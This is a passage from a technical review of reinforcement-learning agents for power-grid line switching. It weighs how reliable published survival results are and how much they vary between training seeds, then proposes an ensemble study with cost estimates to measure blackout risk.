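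Another weakness of the 118-bus result is that a fixed rule that ran every generator at half capacity won 97.0% of the time, against 97.8% for the agent. If both faced 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.7 points, so the test does not establish that the agent is better than the rule. Meng and colleagues note that most of their agent's actions were similar, which fits this result. Still, the agent's loss rate of 2.2% is the closest any of the four studies comes to a conditional cascade probability, though it is for a single policy.

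The 118-bus grid lasted 32% longer, or 1,395 steps, under the best agent of Dwivedi and colleagues than with no control. They give no measure of spread. Since survival must lie between 0 and 8,062 steps, the standard error over 34 months is at most about 620 steps, which is large compared with the gain.

Their 36-bus results contain a useful warning about equal scores. They trained agents with three different penalties for switching a line:

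| Penalty for switching | Average steps survived | Share of critical states in which the agent did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,657 | 2% |
| 1 | 6,604 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 6,761 | 47% |

The three agents survived for about the same time but behaved very differently when a line was near its limit. They come from different recipes, so the table does not show how much difference the seed alone would make.

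### Differences between seeds on a grid

The best evidence on how performance varies between training seeds comes from Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*. They trained PPO agents on the 14-bus grid with eleven ways of presenting the grid to the network, using five seeds for each. Agents using the best design completed 96.7% of test episodes on average. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points, excluding one design in which two runs failed.

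Much of this spread could be test noise. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 episodes, which would give a policy that completes 93% of episodes a standard error of about 4 points. Only the largest spread, for a plain network that receives the grid's data as one long list, clearly exceeds what chance would produce, and even that is modest evidence when eleven designs are compared. However, every seed was tested on the same episodes, so the noise in the comparison is probably smaller than this estimate.

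Degenkolb and colleagues left out the two failed runs, which crashed for numerical reasons. A policy ensemble should leave them out too, because a developer would notice a crash and train again.

Five seeds are common in this field. Van der Sar and colleagues used five, and so does *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark of power-system tasks, with 10 to 50 test episodes per seed. Five seeds may be enough to compare average scores when the methods differ a lot, but they are very few for a risk estimate, because five safe policies are compatible with a training recipe that produces an unsafe policy 45% of the time.

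### No published blackout probability from an ensemble

Two searches of preprints found no study that trains a policy ensemble, simulates cascades under each policy and reports a blackout probability. Such a study may exist as a journal article or a utility's internal study, which the searches did not cover.

None of the closest studies reports blackout risk across repeated training runs of a learned controller. Guo et al. and Rezaei et al. estimate blackout risk for grids without a learned controller. Sami et al. and Meng et al. simulate cascades with a learned controller but report no repeated training. Degenkolb et al. and de Mol et al. repeat the training but measure survival rather than blackout risk.

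### A full study on a 118-bus grid

The design below would fill the gap. It assumes that an operator has ordered a line-switching agent and the training recipe is known, but the developer has not yet trained the agent. The thresholds are examples, and an operator would choose its own.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Recipe | The 118-bus agent of Dwivedi and colleagues |
| Varied between runs | The seed and the 450 months of training data |
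| Acceptance test | Survives at least 25% longer than no control, averaged over 100 new months |
| Initiating fault | Two random lines fail together at a random moment |
| Cascade | More than 10% of demand lost within 24 hours |
| Outer loop | 80 training runs, of which perhaps 60 pass |
| Inner loop | 2,000 faults for each accepted policy |
| Draws | One policy for the whole grid, kept for all 2,000 faults |

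This recipe is a practical choice because Dwivedi and colleagues published their settings, code and training time. The agent can open or close any of 186 lines or do nothing, which gives it 373 possible actions. When it explores during training, it uses a quick linear calculation to favour lines whose removal should relieve the most heavily loaded line without overloading another.

The recipe must include every step up to deployment. For example, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained simpler models to copy a PPO agent. The copies completed 59 of 100 three-week test episodes, while the original completed 37. If a vendor installs such a copy, the analyst has to repeat the copying as well as the original training.

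Grid2Op's companion software can produce new demand and generation series, so each run can have its own training months. A second set of 80 runs should also draw the switching penalty at random between 0 and 1.5, as if the vendor had not disclosed it. The analyst should report the two sets separately.

The acceptance test in the table is far too lenient for a real grid. The best published agent for this recipe keeps the 118-bus grid running for only 20 days on average, and no operator would install it. A realistic test would probably reject all 80 policies. The study would demonstrate the method and measure how much the policies differ, but it would not show that a controller is ready for service.

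Dwivedi and colleagues describe changing demand as the source of randomness in training, so sudden double outages are probably off-distribution, where policies trained from different seeds may differ most. Each policy should get its own random list of faults so that the earlier correction for simulation noise applies. The 120,000 faults across 60 policies would cover nearly all of the 17,205 possible pairs of lines. Choosing pairs with equal probability is a simplification, because a storm is more likely to disable neighbouring lines. An analyst with outage records should use them to set the probabilities instead.

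Grid2Op needs two changes before it can simulate these cascades. The simulation has to continue after the first load is disconnected, cutting demand in each island to match the available generation, so that the analyst can measure the size of the blackout. Lines should also trip at random, with a probability that rises with the overload, as in the model of Zhou and colleagues. Because the policies were trained with Grid2Op's fixed countdown, this second change also tests whether they depend on that countdown. Running the faults again with the original countdown would show how much the risk estimate depends on the tripping rule.

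If none of sixty accepted policies exceeded the tolerable limit, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous policies would be about 5%. If the cascade probability has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across policies, the budget formula gives about 900 faults per policy as the best number for estimating the mean. With 2,000 faults per policy, each policy's own estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, which makes it easier to see which policies exceed a limit such as 0.05. The standard error of the ensemble mean would also be about 0.003, nearly all of it from the limited number of policies.

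In this design, a single agent controls the whole grid. For a regional system like that of de Mol and colleagues, the analyst would draw whole teams of agents, each team from one training run.

### The results to publish

The study should publish one line for every training run, giving its seed, its score in the acceptance test, whether it passed, and the number of large cascades in its 2,000 simulations. Other analysts could then apply their own weights or a stricter acceptance test without repeating the work. A summary table would contain these rows for each set of runs:

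| Row | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Runs started, crashed, rejected and accepted | Shows how much selection took place |
| Mean cascade probability, with its standard error | Gives the risk for a single fault |
| Standard deviation across policies, corrected for simulation noise | Shows how much depends on the training run |
| Share of policies above 0.05, with a 95% interval | Estimates the chance that the installed policy exceeds the limit |
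| Lowest and highest cascade probability | Identifies policies worth examining |
| Cascade probability with no control | Shows whether the agent helps at all |
| Mean with Grid2Op's original tripping rule | Shows how much depends on the simulator |

### The cost

Dwivedi and colleagues trained each 118-bus agent for 15 hours. The simulation time is harder to estimate. On the 14-bus grid, an agent that van der Sar and colleagues tested took about 370 milliseconds to simulate up to 133 actions, or roughly 3 milliseconds each. Assuming 20 milliseconds per step on the larger grid, a month takes nearly three minutes and a 24-hour cascade simulation about six seconds. The main set of runs would then cost:

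| Work | Machine-hours |
|---|---|
| Training 80 policies | 1,200 |
| Testing each on 100 months | 360 |
| Simulating 2,000 faults for each of 60 policies | 190 |
| Total | 1,750 |

With 80 machines, this would take about a day. Adding the second set of runs and repeating the main set's faults with the original tripping rule would bring the total to about 3,700 machine-hours. If the simulator took 100 milliseconds per step instead of 20, the main set alone would take about 3,950 machine-hours.

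Other methods need more training. Marchesini and colleagues limited each run to 48 hours, and 80 runs of that length would take 3,840 hours. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) reached 98.4% survival on the 14-bus grid with an agent that searches through possible future actions. The agent needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for PPO. The survival figure averages the peak scores of four runs, so it probably overstates how well a typical finished policy performs.

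Computing time does not explain why nobody has published such a study. One results table in *RL2Grid* compares nine variants on four grids, with five runs each. If every run reached the 48-hour limit, those 180 runs would take 8,640 hours, more than twice as long as training an 80-policy ensemble under the same limit. The benchmark divided its runs among many variants because it was designed to compare them.

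Researchers could make a first estimate without new training. Degenkolb and colleagues finished training 53 policies on the 14-bus grid. If they kept the trained networks, an analyst could run every policy through all 190 pairs of line outages at many times of day and year. Each design has at most five policies, so the results would provide little information about rare bad policies, but they could show whether policies with similar survival scores have different cascade probabilities.
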